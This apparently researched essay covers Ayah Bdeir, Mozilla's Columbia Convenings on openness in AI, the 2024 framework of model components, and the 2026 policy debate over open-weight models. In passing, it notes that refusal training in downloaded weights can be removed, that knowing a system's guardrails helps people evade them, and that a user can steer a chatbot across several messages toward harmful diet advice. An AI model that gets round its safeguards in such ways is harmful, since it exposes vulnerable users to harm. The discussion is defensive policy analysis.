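# Ayah Bdeir and the Mozilla-led push for openness in AI

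## Ayah Bdeir's career and her case for open AI

Ayah Bdeir (born 1982) is a Lebanese-Syrian-Canadian engineer and entrepreneur. Since January 2026 she has been chief executive of Current AI, a nonprofit that funds and builds open AI for public use with money from governments, foundations and companies. She previously led AI strategy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and before that she founded littleBits, which sold electronic building blocks to families and schools. In each job she has argued that people outside a technology company should be able to inspect and change what it makes.

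That view puts her in the middle of a dispute over whether AI developers should publish their models for anyone to download. In July 2026, Dario Amodei wrote *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) in response to reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese downloadable models. Many technology companies had signed a letter defending such models. Washington debated a ban but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On 4 August, the Trump administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test downloadable models, according to two people familiar with the discussions cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Nine days later, the White House was reportedly preparing to test powerful downloadable models after all (PYMNTS, *White House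 AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, 2026).

The best-known people in this argument have a commercial interest in it. Amodei runs Anthropic, which charges for access to its Claude models and keeps them on its own servers. Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Bdeir doesn't sell models or chips, but she does raise money on the promise that open AI can work.

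### From circuit boards to AI

Bdeir grew up in Beirut, studied computer engineering and sociology there, and earned a master's degree at the MIT Media Lab in 2006. Two years later, as an artist at Eyebeam, a New York art and technology lab, she made the first prototype of littleBits, small circuits that snap together with magnets and each do one job, such as supplying power or lighting a lamp. She meant them for designers, but children took to them at the first demonstrations. She founded the littleBits company in 2011, and it had reached about 20,000 schools when she sold it in 2019.

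Bdeir described what she learned from this in a 2026 interview with MIT Solve, an MIT programme for social entrepreneurs. The interview appears in Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief*. A child who snaps two pieces together and sees a light come on feels wonder, she said, but also pride at having made it happen. AI as most people encounter it leaves no room for that pride. She called it "so black box", something that a handful of companies bestow on everyone else.

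Alongside the company, she worked on open-source hardware, the practice of publishing a device's design so that others can build it, alter it and sell their own versions. According to her current *Biography*, she co-wrote the first Open Source Hardware Definition. It is fairly clear what the maker of a circuit board has to publish, because a competent stranger can build another one from the drawings and the parts list. AI has no obvious equivalent to these documents, and much of the later argument at Mozilla was about what the equivalent should be.

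She joined Mozilla in 2023 as a senior advisor. An earlier version of her *Biography* describes her role as spanning the Mozilla Foundation, the venture fund, the start-up Mozilla.ai and the corporation that makes the browser. At Mozilla she co-led the Columbia Convenings, two meetings in 2024 on openness in AI.

### What a developer can publish

Suppose a supermarket's phone app has a cooking assistant that suggests a dinner when a shopper types in what is left in the fridge. The supermarket almost certainly built the assistant on someone else's foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trained on broad data (billions of pages of text, including cookbooks) and that other companies adapt to many tasks. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model responds to "two eggs and half a cabbage". Anyone who has the weights can run the model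 and alter it.

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private. The supermarket must then send every question to the developer's computers and pay for the replies, and it loses its assistant if the developer cuts off access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the supermarket can run the assistant on its own machines and train it further, for example on Lebanese dishes. Nobody can take the model back, but the supermarket still cannot look up which cookbooks the developer used to train it.

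Open-source AI is supposed to go further, leaving people free to use, study, modify and share it, but there is a long-running disagreement about what a developer must publish to make those freedoms real. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, asks for the training data and code as well as the weights. By that standard, OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source, while Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models are open-weight. With an open-source model, a critic could count the Lebanese cookbooks in the training data of the supermarket's assistant, add more and train it again. Such models are rare, and most of what the news calls open AI is open-weight. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body that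 maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for.

The shopper uses the model as part of an AI system, which also includes the app's interface, the supermarket's instructions to the model (suggest only what is in stock), the filter that removes nut dishes for customers with allergies, and the computers it all runs on. Someone who downloads the same model gets the weights without the nut filter. Some more serious safeguards, meaning measures that reduce harmful use or output, are also missing from the download. Anthropic screens questions to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work and can close a user's account, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A developer can do neither when its model runs on someone else's computer. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and downloaded weights keep that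 training, but researchers have found it surprisingly easy to undo.

### Three premises

In the MIT Solve interview, Bdeir gave a three-part argument when asked what openness protects. She defended openness in general and did not say which models developers should release, so each part needs further reasoning before anyone can use it to decide what to do with a particular model's weights.

Bdeir began by arguing that technology governs every part of life and so should take everyone into account. Most people will never work for a large Silicon Valley company, and she said openness is the best way to make their experience count in the design, because it gives them access wherever they are. Few people would dispute her democratic premise that technology should take everyone into account. Her claim that openness is the best mechanism is harder to defend, because laws, public consultation and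 competition between companies also give people some influence over technology. To justify releasing a model's weights on these grounds, one has to show that the people she has in mind could do something with the weights that they could not do otherwise.

Mozilla offers two cases of people owning a tool that nobody would have rented to them. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. The Māori licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so having a say can also mean declining to share. These are small models, though. Simon Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some large models need specialised hardware,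 and the most common complaint in Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers was the cost of infrastructure and computing.

Those were also developers, and Shreeharsh Kelkar (2026) objects in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* that the open-source software movement set out to free the computer user but freed the developer instead. For example, it makes little difference to the shopper with the cooking assistant whether the supermarket downloaded its model or rented it, because she cannot change it either way. Bdeir's premise is strongest where a group that answers to the public, like the Māori broadcaster, uses the weights on behalf of the people who are meant to benefit.

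Her second premise is that AI exists because of open source, and that it is wrong for companies to close off the gains of decades of shared work. She said that doing so also breaks with the way the field made its progress. Kelkar quotes a researcher in the field, Ben Recht, whose recollections support her account of the history. Recht remembers a much more open world of optimisation research and says that with large language models, machine learning "took a hard 180 into a world of consolidated, closed development."

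The history alone does not establish Bdeir's moral claim. Many open-source licences expressly allow a company to build a closed product on shared code, so the duty she has in mind must be one of fairness, which does not determine what a company should give back. The companies took papers, code and tools, and could contribute the same kinds of things in return while keeping their weights. Even a company that did owe the public its weights might be right to withhold them if they were dangerous, much as Plato thought one should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad. Closing models has also not obviously slowed progress in capability. In October 2026 the eight highest-ranked models on a leading independent leaderboard were all closed, according to *Media Monitor*. Bdeir may well mean progress in who gets to contribute, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

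The third premise is practical, and she illustrates it with a story. About two years before the interview, she was hosting an iftar, the meal that ends the day's fast in Ramadan, and asked an AI image generator for a picture for the flyer. She expected it to take seven minutes. The picture showed small, nearly empty plates lined up as if in an expensive restaurant. The hummus was orange, and the tabbouleh was rice with a few bits of parsley. There was a bowl of fruit but no water for people who had fasted all day. She remembers spending an entire day trying to find out where the data came from, what images the model had learned from and how it made its decisions. She attributes the result to much of the available imagery of the Arab world being colonial and reflecting Western ideas of the Middle East. That is plausible, but she does not describe finding the images responsible.

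A bad AI-generated flyer does little harm, but Bdeir argues that police forces, immigration departments and armies also use AI, that it often makes mistakes, and that outsiders cannot examine its mistakes when the system is closed. Outsiders can still examine closed systems in part. Researchers can put thousands of questions to a system and study the answers, a company can give chosen auditors access under contract, and a regulator can demand the company's records. An argument for release has to show that these methods fall short in the case at hand and that publication would expose the part at fault.

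Publishing the weights would probably not have been enough in her own example. Researchers could have run the image model and probed its workings, but two of her three questions were about data, and the weights contain no list of the pictures the model learned from. The product might also have caused the fault by rewording her request before passing it to the model. She needed the training data and a description of the product, which open-weight releases seldom include. Similarly, publishing a foundation model would not show how a police force set it up or what officers do with the results.

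Finding a flaw is also different from fixing it. Joe Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. If an outsider discovers a flaw, the developer can release a corrected model but cannot correct the copies people already have.

Bdeir and Amodei agree on much of this. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. Models that could do serious damage are harder to judge, and Bdeir's premises set no threshold for them. Any answer would also soon be out of date. According to Hedlin, in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

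When Bdeir tries to persuade governments, she leads with "resilience and sovereignty", because she thinks openness will not sell on safety alone. She drew a comparison in the interview with littleBits, which she said people bought because it was fun, not because it would make their children cleverer. Governments worry that political decisions in the United States could affect the technology companies they depend on. The weights alone do much to address this worry, since a ministry with a copy and the computers to run it can keep using the model whatever happens in Washington.

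### The 2023 Joint Statement

Mozilla's campaign began in autumn 2023, when tight control over AI models seemed a real prospect. On 1 and 2 November the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. World leaders attended, along with the heads of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The summit opened with a focus on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. There was also talk of requiring a licence for large language models, which power chatbots.

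Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out at the end of October, just before the leaders met. Its signatories rejected the idea that tight, proprietary control of foundation models is the only way to protect society from large-scale harm, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst." They acknowledged that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but said the same is true of proprietary technology. They called for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, to support independent research into AI's capabilities and harms, give regulators tools to monitor large AI systems, and make entry easier for new developers.

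The list has reached 1,821 signatures, of which Bdeir's is the forty-fourth. Near hers are the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whose companies were then releasing open-weight models and stood to lose from restrictions. The signatories said they held different views on how open-source AI should be managed and released. Their number is good evidence that many informed people opposed making closed control the only route to safety, but much weaker evidence of how many of them would have published any particular model.

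They also gave little evidence for their central claim, that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, beyond saying that this had happened "time and time again". A week later, two of the signatories, Surman and François, gave an example in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), writing that open source had already helped to catch critical bugs in tools that AI developers use. But those bugs were in software, which a programmer can read line by line, and nobody can read a model's weights that way. Surman and François also conceded that open source is no panacea and that companies can twist it to consolidate their power.

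Bdeir was one of many people who signed the statement, and her own views differ from it. In her interview, she says that closing off AI is simply wrong, which is a much stronger claim than any in the statement. Much of her other work on the subject is also collective. The publications that Bdeir lists on her website include papers on a framework for openness, on training datasets and on AI safety that came out of work with Mozilla, Columbia University, the research group EleutherAI and others.

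The campaign soon moved from open letters to government consultations. In the week of the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order directing the US Commerce Department to gather views on foundation models with widely available weights. In March 2024, Mozilla joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, in a letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" before regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024). Mozilla promised the department a longer submission drawing on the first Columbia Convening in February, where Bdeir and some of her fellow signatories had tried to work out what "open" should mean for a foundation model.

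## The 2024 framework for describing how open an AI system is

Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held the first Columbia Convening, a one-day meeting of more than 40 people, on 29 February 2024. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) names 44 of them. They included Yann LeCun of Meta, Nathan Lambert of Ai2, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies. Eleven, including Bdeir, held posts at Mozilla or one of its offshoots, and nobody came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

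Although the participants were sympathetic to openness, they disagreed about how much a developer should release. Some favoured releasing models in stages, while others wanted every part of an AI system to be as open as possible. A subgroup had written a background document, and the participants spent the day arguing over its diagram of the AI stack. Mozilla then issued two summaries in March, one for developers (Marda (2024), *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*) and one for policymakers (Tiwari (2024), *Policy Readout*).

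The main result came in May, when sixteen of the participants, again including Bdeir, published *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024). They describe the parts of an AI system that a developer can open, and deliberately list no requirements. That choice probably made the paper possible. Lambert thinks an open-source model must come with its training data, and Maffulli's organisation was drafting a definition that would require less, but both could endorse a list of parts.

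### Why the software definition does not carry over

The definition of open-source software relies on source code, the text that programmers write and edit. A compiler turns this text into a program that a machine can run. Anyone with the source code can see what the program does, change a line and compile it again.

It is unclear what plays the role of source code in AI. Some developers compare training to compiling, with the data and training code as the source and the weights as the compiled program. This comparison fits what happens when something is wrong with the data. Basdevant and colleagues know of no simple way to remove a piece of information from a finished model, so a developer who has to remove it may need to go back to the data and train again.

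Other developers point out that people often adapt models without seeing the original data. They edit the weights by training them a little further. The training code looks most like ordinary source code, but it doesn't produce a model on its own.

The supermarket needs only the weights to add Lebanese dishes to its cooking assistant. But if a publisher withdraws permission to use a cookbook that was in the original training data, the supermarket depends on whoever has the data and can afford to repeat the training.

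### The parts of a model and of a system

Basdevant and colleagues start with the model, which they divide into datasets, code and weights. Each of these has parts that a developer can publish separately:

- **Datasets.** The largest is the pre-training data, often a snapshot of much of the web. Smaller sets teach the model a task (example dialogues, for instance), record which of several answers people preferred, or test the finished model.
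- **Code.** Developers write code to clean the data, train the model, adapt it, test it and run it. The authors also put the model's architecture and the supporting software libraries here.
- **Weights.** Besides the final weights, there are checkpoints saved during training, versions adapted to one task, and compressed versions for smaller machines. Some developers also train a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training and has weights of its own.

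The model is the middle layer of a larger system. The infrastructure below it includes chips, storage, drivers and compilers. The product above it includes the interface, the standing instructions to the model and the records of use. The supermarket's instruction to suggest only what is in stock is part of the product, and the supermarket could publish it without knowing how the model was made.

Documentation, safeguards and licensing apply to all these layers, and the authors call them attributes to distinguish them from the components themselves. Choosing a licence is a separate decision from publishing weights, so two developers could publish equally good weights, one allowing anyone to use them commercially and the other allowing only research. The authors treat safeguards as an attribute because they think safety depends more on the whole system and its setting than on the model.

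The framework is mainly for systems whose weights people can download, so it is less useful for describing a closed model whose maker publishes, say, its test results. The paper's guide to the components also focuses on the benefits of opening each one. Tiwari's summary is more balanced, with a table that lists both benefits and drawbacks. For example, published datasets can expose personal information, and detailed knowledge of a system's guardrails can help people get around them. Reading both would help anyone using the framework to decide on a release.

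### Which component brings which benefit

The paper lists fifteen possible benefits of openness. Several concern research and education: reproducible results, shared knowledge, work on bias, faster innovation and unforeseen uses. Others are economic: a wider community of developers, more competition, cheaper procurement and less dependence on one supplier. The rest are cultural diversity, accountability, security, tools for regulators, lower energy use and recourse for people harmed by a decision.

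No single component provides all of these. A ministry that wants independence from its supplier needs the final weights, the code to run them and a licence that covers its use, but the training data would add little. A scientist who wants to reproduce a result may need code, data and weights together, as Marda notes. The scientist also needs the exact wording of the test questions, because even spacing and punctuation can change a model's score. Someone who wants to know where a bias came from needs the training data above all, as Bdeir found with her iftar flyer.

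Recourse does not fit the framework well. Basdevant and colleagues write that closed systems offer none, which is too strong. Someone wrongly refused a visa may be able to appeal even if the immigration department's software is secret, and publishing the model's weights would not create a right of appeal where there was none. A record of how the department used the system and somewhere to complain would help. The framework does include complaint procedures, under the policies that come with a release.

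They give many examples of this kind but no complete guide matching benefits to components. According to Marda, participants had wanted one, so that a developer could start from a goal and find out what to open. Without such a guide, a developer can still publish weights in the name of accountability even though the people holding it to account needed the data.

### Apertus and Mistral Large 4

Two models called "open" show how much the components can differ. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre CSCS and several partners, and it now runs inside Current AI's chat product, Alpha Chat. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) presents the model as both open and legally compliant, and two of the project's advisers came from the law firm Vischer. Mistral Large 4, the flagship model of the French company Mistral, has about a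 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Mistral offered a preview on its own servers on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October.

| Part | Apertus | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published in two sizes, with checkpoints from training | Published, with a compressed version |
| Training data | From openly available sources, with the scripts that prepare it | Not in the release; described as covering more than 160 languages |
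| Training code | Published | Not in the release |
| Documentation | Full technical report | Model card; technical report promised |
| Licence | Permissive | Free, except for companies that sell access to hosted models |

According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the licence for Large 4 lets most companies run the model internally, modify it, redistribute it, or build it into a product. A company whose business is hosting models for others needs a separate licence for any commercial use. The boundary depends on whether customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", which the licence does not define. The supermarket's assistant would probably be fine, since shoppers can only ask it about dinner, but the case is less clear for a product that lets customers type whatever they like.

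Hardware is another restriction, though it does not appear in any licence. The standard version of Large 4 runs on eight high-end Nvidia data-centre chips. The compressed version still needs four, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Large 4 also comes with some safeguards in the weights. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest figure it measured among open models. It has also said that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems and that it will tighten the protections over the coming months. People who run their own copy will get the improvements only if they install a new version.

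Mistral says that Large 4 gives organisations the power to "own, customize, and control their AI." This is largely true for a bank with its own data centre, given the weights and the licence. Mistral also advertises the model's "clear lineage from inception to release", but customers have to trust this claim, because checking where a model came from requires the data or at least a detailed record of the training. Someone studying Apertus has far more information to check.

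Mistral accurately calls Large 4 "open-weight". Microsoft more loosely advertised the previous model, Mistral Large 3, as the strongest "fully open" model from outside China, a description that fit little beyond the licence. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that examines models part by part, found the weights and a standard open-source licence but no training code or information about the training data.

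Mistral also uses the word "open" loosely. On its documentation page *Model weights*, the company says it "open-sources" its models, but it lists several under licences for research or non-production use. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers another of its models, is named after one of the most permissive software licences but withholds the rights from companies with monthly revenue above $20 million. A customer who saw only the word "open" would not know which of these terms applied.

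### Three ways to define openness

Basdevant and colleagues sort earlier attempts at a definition into gradients, scores and yes-or-no tests.

The best-known gradient comes from a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman, who worked at the model-sharing company Hugging Face and attended the convening. She set out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through an API (a connection that lets other software send the model questions), downloadable, and fully open. Its great advantage is that it gives developers options between keeping a model secret and giving everything away. Mistral used one in October, when it had security firms and state authorities probe Large 4 for three weeks before anyone could download it. The weakness is that a single scale mixes up different things, so a developer that published all its data but kept its weights private would have no natural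 place on it.

"Opening up ChatGPT", a 2023 project by Andreas Liesenfeld, Alianda Lopez and Mark Dingemanse at Radboud University, took the scoring approach. They judged models on 13 criteria covering availability, documentation and access. For most criteria, a model could be open, partly open or closed. This makes a claim like Microsoft's easy to check, because anybody can see the gaps in the list. Totals are less trustworthy, because a developer can collect points for a model card and a published paper while withholding the data, which may be the only thing a particular researcher needs. EleutherAI, which had two people at the convening, raised a related worry about a different index with 100 indicators. It warned that scores can turn transparency into a goal in itself, when it should serve another goal, such as accountability.

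The Open Source Initiative prefers a yes-or-no test, under which an AI system is open source only if people are free to use, study, modify and share it without asking permission. Laws and purchasing contracts need a clear threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, spares open-source models some documentation duties, so somebody has to decide which models qualify. Large 4 fails the test on its licence alone, because hosting companies have to ask Mistral's permission.

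Training data was the most disputed issue. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, released in October 2024, requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system, but not the data itself. Critics argue that people cannot fully study or modify a model without its data, which revives the argument over what counts as source code. Supporters of the compromise argue that developers often have no right to republish their training data, such as medical records or copyrighted books, and that under a stricter rule no model trained on such material could be called open source.

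Both sides have a point, but they defend different freedoms. With a good description of the data, a critic can learn that Lebanese cookbooks are scarce but cannot retrain the model with more of them. People who care mainly about inspection can accept version 1.0, but anyone who wants to be able to rebuild a model has good reason to side with Lambert.

### Can a description prevent misuse of the word?

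The 2024 framework cannot stop a company from calling a restricted model open, because it sets no requirements that a model could fail. A company could even use the framework to justify the label, by pointing to the two or three components it had published and calling that its own form of openness.

Basdevant and colleagues intended others to add requirements to their framework. They use the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework to show how this could work. It sorts models into three classes according to which components they include and whether each has a suitable open licence. The lowest class covers the minimum that people need to use a model, and the highest covers everything from the raw data to the research paper. Basdevant and colleagues lay the Model Openness Framework's 17 components over their own diagram and note that the Open Source Initiative's draft definition drew on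 11 of them.

This is a reasonable division of labour, but the example gives it limited support because the Linux Foundation published its classes two months before the paper came out. The classes fit the description but were not based on it. The framework is more useful for giving buyers and journalists the right questions. Someone who asks for the training data, the training code and the licence can spot a false claim of "fully open" in a few minutes. Companies have little reason to stop using the phrase, though, until a regulator or a large customer insists on a definition.

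*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) raises a different problem. A model can have every component in place and still be of no use to the people it was meant for. The paper distinguishes the properties of a release (which parts are available and on what terms), the actions these allow (using, studying, changing) and the effects people hope for, such as autonomy. Most frameworks look at one of the three and take the others for granted.

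Their remedy comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how people, machines and institutions interact, not only in broken parts. They apply it to a hypothetical organisation that builds a language model for a minority dialect and publishes the weights, code, data and documentation under a licence that allows everything. The dialect's speakers may still lack the computers or training to adapt the model, or may not know that "open source" means they are allowed to. Discussions about the model may never take place in their dialect, and the data may belong to a third party that closes the next version. Even if local institutions adapt the model, they may lack the staff to maintain it without the original developer's help.

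All of this is plausible, and Basdevant and colleagues had already conceded the point about hardware, writing that openness does not necessarily solve the concentration of access in rich laboratories. But Paris and Rismani test their lessons only on a fictional case and offer no way to measure the result. Their approach also has the odd consequence that, if openness depends on what users can afford, a model becomes more open when chip prices fall, even though its developer has done nothing. It seems clearer to use "open" only for what the developer releases and to ask separately whether the release helped anyone. Developers who justify a release by its benefits to a community should have to say both what they released and whether it helped.

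### Uptake

The convening's work first appeared in responses to the US Commerce Department's consultation on open-weight models. According to Basdevant and colleagues, the submissions from Mozilla, Meta, Hugging Face and the Center for Democracy and Technology all referred to it. All four had sent people to the meeting, so the references show that participants found a shared vocabulary useful, but are little evidence of whether it persuaded anyone else. In *Exploring openness in AI*, the Open Source Initiative, another participant, called the paper "a welcome addition" to its own work on a definition. Paris and Rismani, who had no part in the convening, cite the paper only for the narrower point that AI systems have different components from ordinary software.

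In June 2024, Mozilla and EleutherAI held a separate meeting on open datasets. Stefan Baack, Stella Biderman and colleagues, including Bdeir, published the results in January 2025 as *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*. They found that fear of lawsuits had made developers less willing to say what they trained on. Building a large collection from public-domain and openly licensed material was also hard, because records of who owns a work are often missing or wrong and digitising printed books is expensive. Marda had reported a similar concern from the first convening: data may stay closed because it is costly or legally sensitive, even if the developer would prefer to release it. Publishing data can therefore be harder than publishing weights, because the developer may have to start collecting again.

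## Whether openness makes AI safer

The 2023 Joint Statement asserted that public scrutiny makes technology safer but did not explain how this would work for AI. The second Columbia Convening, held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, was an attempt to explain this. Bdeir organised it with Camille François and Ludovic Péran of Columbia. In their announcement, *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety* (François, Bdeir and Péran, 2024), they said they wanted to help people who build products on open models make those products safe, and to influence the AI summit that France would host the following February.

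Twelve people spent six weeks writing a 40-page background document, and more than 45 attended the meeting. The resulting paper came out in June 2025, with the three organisers as lead authors. Their co-authors included researchers from Meta, Mistral and the AI Now Institute, and one from Google DeepMind, although Google had sent nobody to the first convening.

### The case that openness helps

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) first argues that openness allows outside scrutiny. People who have a model's weights can study how it produces its answers as well as the answers themselves. Google DeepMind, for example, published Gemma Scope, a set of tools for examining the inner workings of its open-weight Gemma models. Even partial access can help, such as access to the probability behind each of a safety filter's verdicts. Some standard measures of the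 filter's accuracy require that probability, but several commercial services return only the verdict.

They also want developers to share safety tools. A company that rents a closed model usually gets some filters with it, but one that downloads a model has to assemble its own, often from tools that duplicate one another or don't work together. Shared tools would make this cheaper. Running its own filters also protects a company from a supplier suddenly changing them. Communities could adapt open tools to their own languages and views of what is harmful.

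Like the 2024 framework, the paper treats safety as a property of the whole AI system in its setting. Speech-to-text software that invents a sentence does little harm in a podcast transcript, but in a hospital it can add an imaginary treatment to a patient's record. François and colleagues report that this has happened. They compare such patients, who may never have used the software, to pedestrians, whom car safety standards can ignore while protecting drivers.

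### A map of hazards and tools

The most practical part of the paper is a set of tables that match hazards, such as risks to children or biased output, with five stages of work on a model after its initial training. The content safety row covers output about violence, self-harm, hate and similar subjects.

| Stage | Examples of what existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data for tuning and testing | Collections of harmful and harmless answers | Common labels, so that developers could combine collections |
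| Tuning the model | Methods to make safeguards harder to remove | Guidance on which method suits which use |
| Filtering | Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, models that check questions and answers | Filters for uses other than English text chat |
| Evaluation | Benchmarks and automated simulations of hostile users | Common standards, and more tests of long conversations |
| Monitoring | A watermark for AI-generated text | Most of the tools for watching a model in use |

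Suppose a customer of the supermarket with the cooking assistant has an eating disorder, and over ten messages in Arabic gradually steers the assistant towards a starvation diet. A filter built for English may not recognise the request. The supermarket's tests may not have revealed the problem either, because most ask the model one question and judge the one reply. With few monitoring tools, the supermarket might not find out afterwards.

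The map shows developers where tools are scarce, but being on the map doesn't mean a tool works. François and colleagues themselves cite research that found many tools in an OECD catalogue relied on faulty or discredited measures.

They propose five directions for research: giving affected communities a say in safety systems, building more adaptable content filters, mapping and filling the gaps in open safety tools, working out how to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) safe, and finding harms that common definitions of safety omit, such as military targeting and damage to the climate. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, which develops and distributes open-source safety components so that small companies don't have to write everything themselves.

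The paper deals mainly with accidents and with misuse by people of limited skill. François and colleagues excluded determined, experienced attackers and advanced security attacks, such as corrupting the data a model learns from. They also excluded nearly all measures a developer could take during initial training, except keeping child abuse images out of the data. They chose this scope because they thought the debate about openness had concentrated on malicious people and neglected careless deployment, which causes much of the harm today. Given this scope, someone could accept the whole paper and still oppose publishing a model that can break into company networks.

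### The case for restricting powerful models

If nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, its developer has a reason to wait before publishing it, because a published model can never be taken back.

The developer also gives up its power to monitor and ban users, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards built into them.

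The convening's emphasis on whole systems leaves this objection unanswered and in one respect strengthens it. The supermarket's filter has no effect on a criminal who downloads the same weights. If most of a system's safety comes from parts outside the model, most of that safety is missing when an attacker builds a different system with the same model.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argue that people may discover a dangerous threshold only after someone has published a model that crosses it. This is a good reason to test early, but a much weaker reason to restrict models with no plausible route to serious harm, such as the Māori broadcaster's speech models.

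### The July 2026 letter

The two sides argued in public in July 2026, when Washington was considering limits on Chinese models. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla, said openness could be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

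Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon had joined by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. Microsoft, which led the effort, closed the list with more than 270 names.

Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei gave his reasons in the company's reply a few days later. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Biology worries him most, because building defences against a new pathogen takes years even if everything goes well. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the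 results should be used to judge whether openness adds to the risk.

Critics attribute such views to commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others warn that scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Anthropic would gain if its open competitors had to meet costly requirements. But signatories such as Nvidia have commercial interests too, and such interests don't predict everyone's behaviour. OpenAI, for example, sells mostly closed models but signed within days of that report. Each side's claims about safety need checking against the evidence.

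### Whether scrutiny requires publication

Governments can examine a model before its developer publishes it. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a joint report on the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its developer, Moonshot, was due to publish the weights at the end of the month. AISI has also tested OpenAI's closed models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. François and colleagues themselves accept that auditors could trace how a developer built a closed model.

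But auditors depend on the developer or a law to give them access. Researchers could test GLM-5.3 without permission from Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that released it in August 2026. By the end of October, CAISI, Anthropic and the research group Epoch AI had all published findings about the model's hacking abilities. AISI adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to a model's weights.

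All three reports came too late to influence the decision to publish GLM-5.3. Private testing before release is therefore the better way to look for dangerous capabilities. Public access is better for questions that an official tester is unlikely to ask, such as whether an image model can depict tabbouleh accurately.

### Marginal risk

Most things a malicious person could do with an open-weight model are also possible with other tools. The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the danger this adds to that already posed by closed models and everything else available.

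OpenAI tried to estimate the added risk before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. It trained a version to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. A later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls this standard a moving target because each release raises the baseline for the next. A long series of small increases in risk could therefore add up to a large one, even if every developer reported its own increase honestly.

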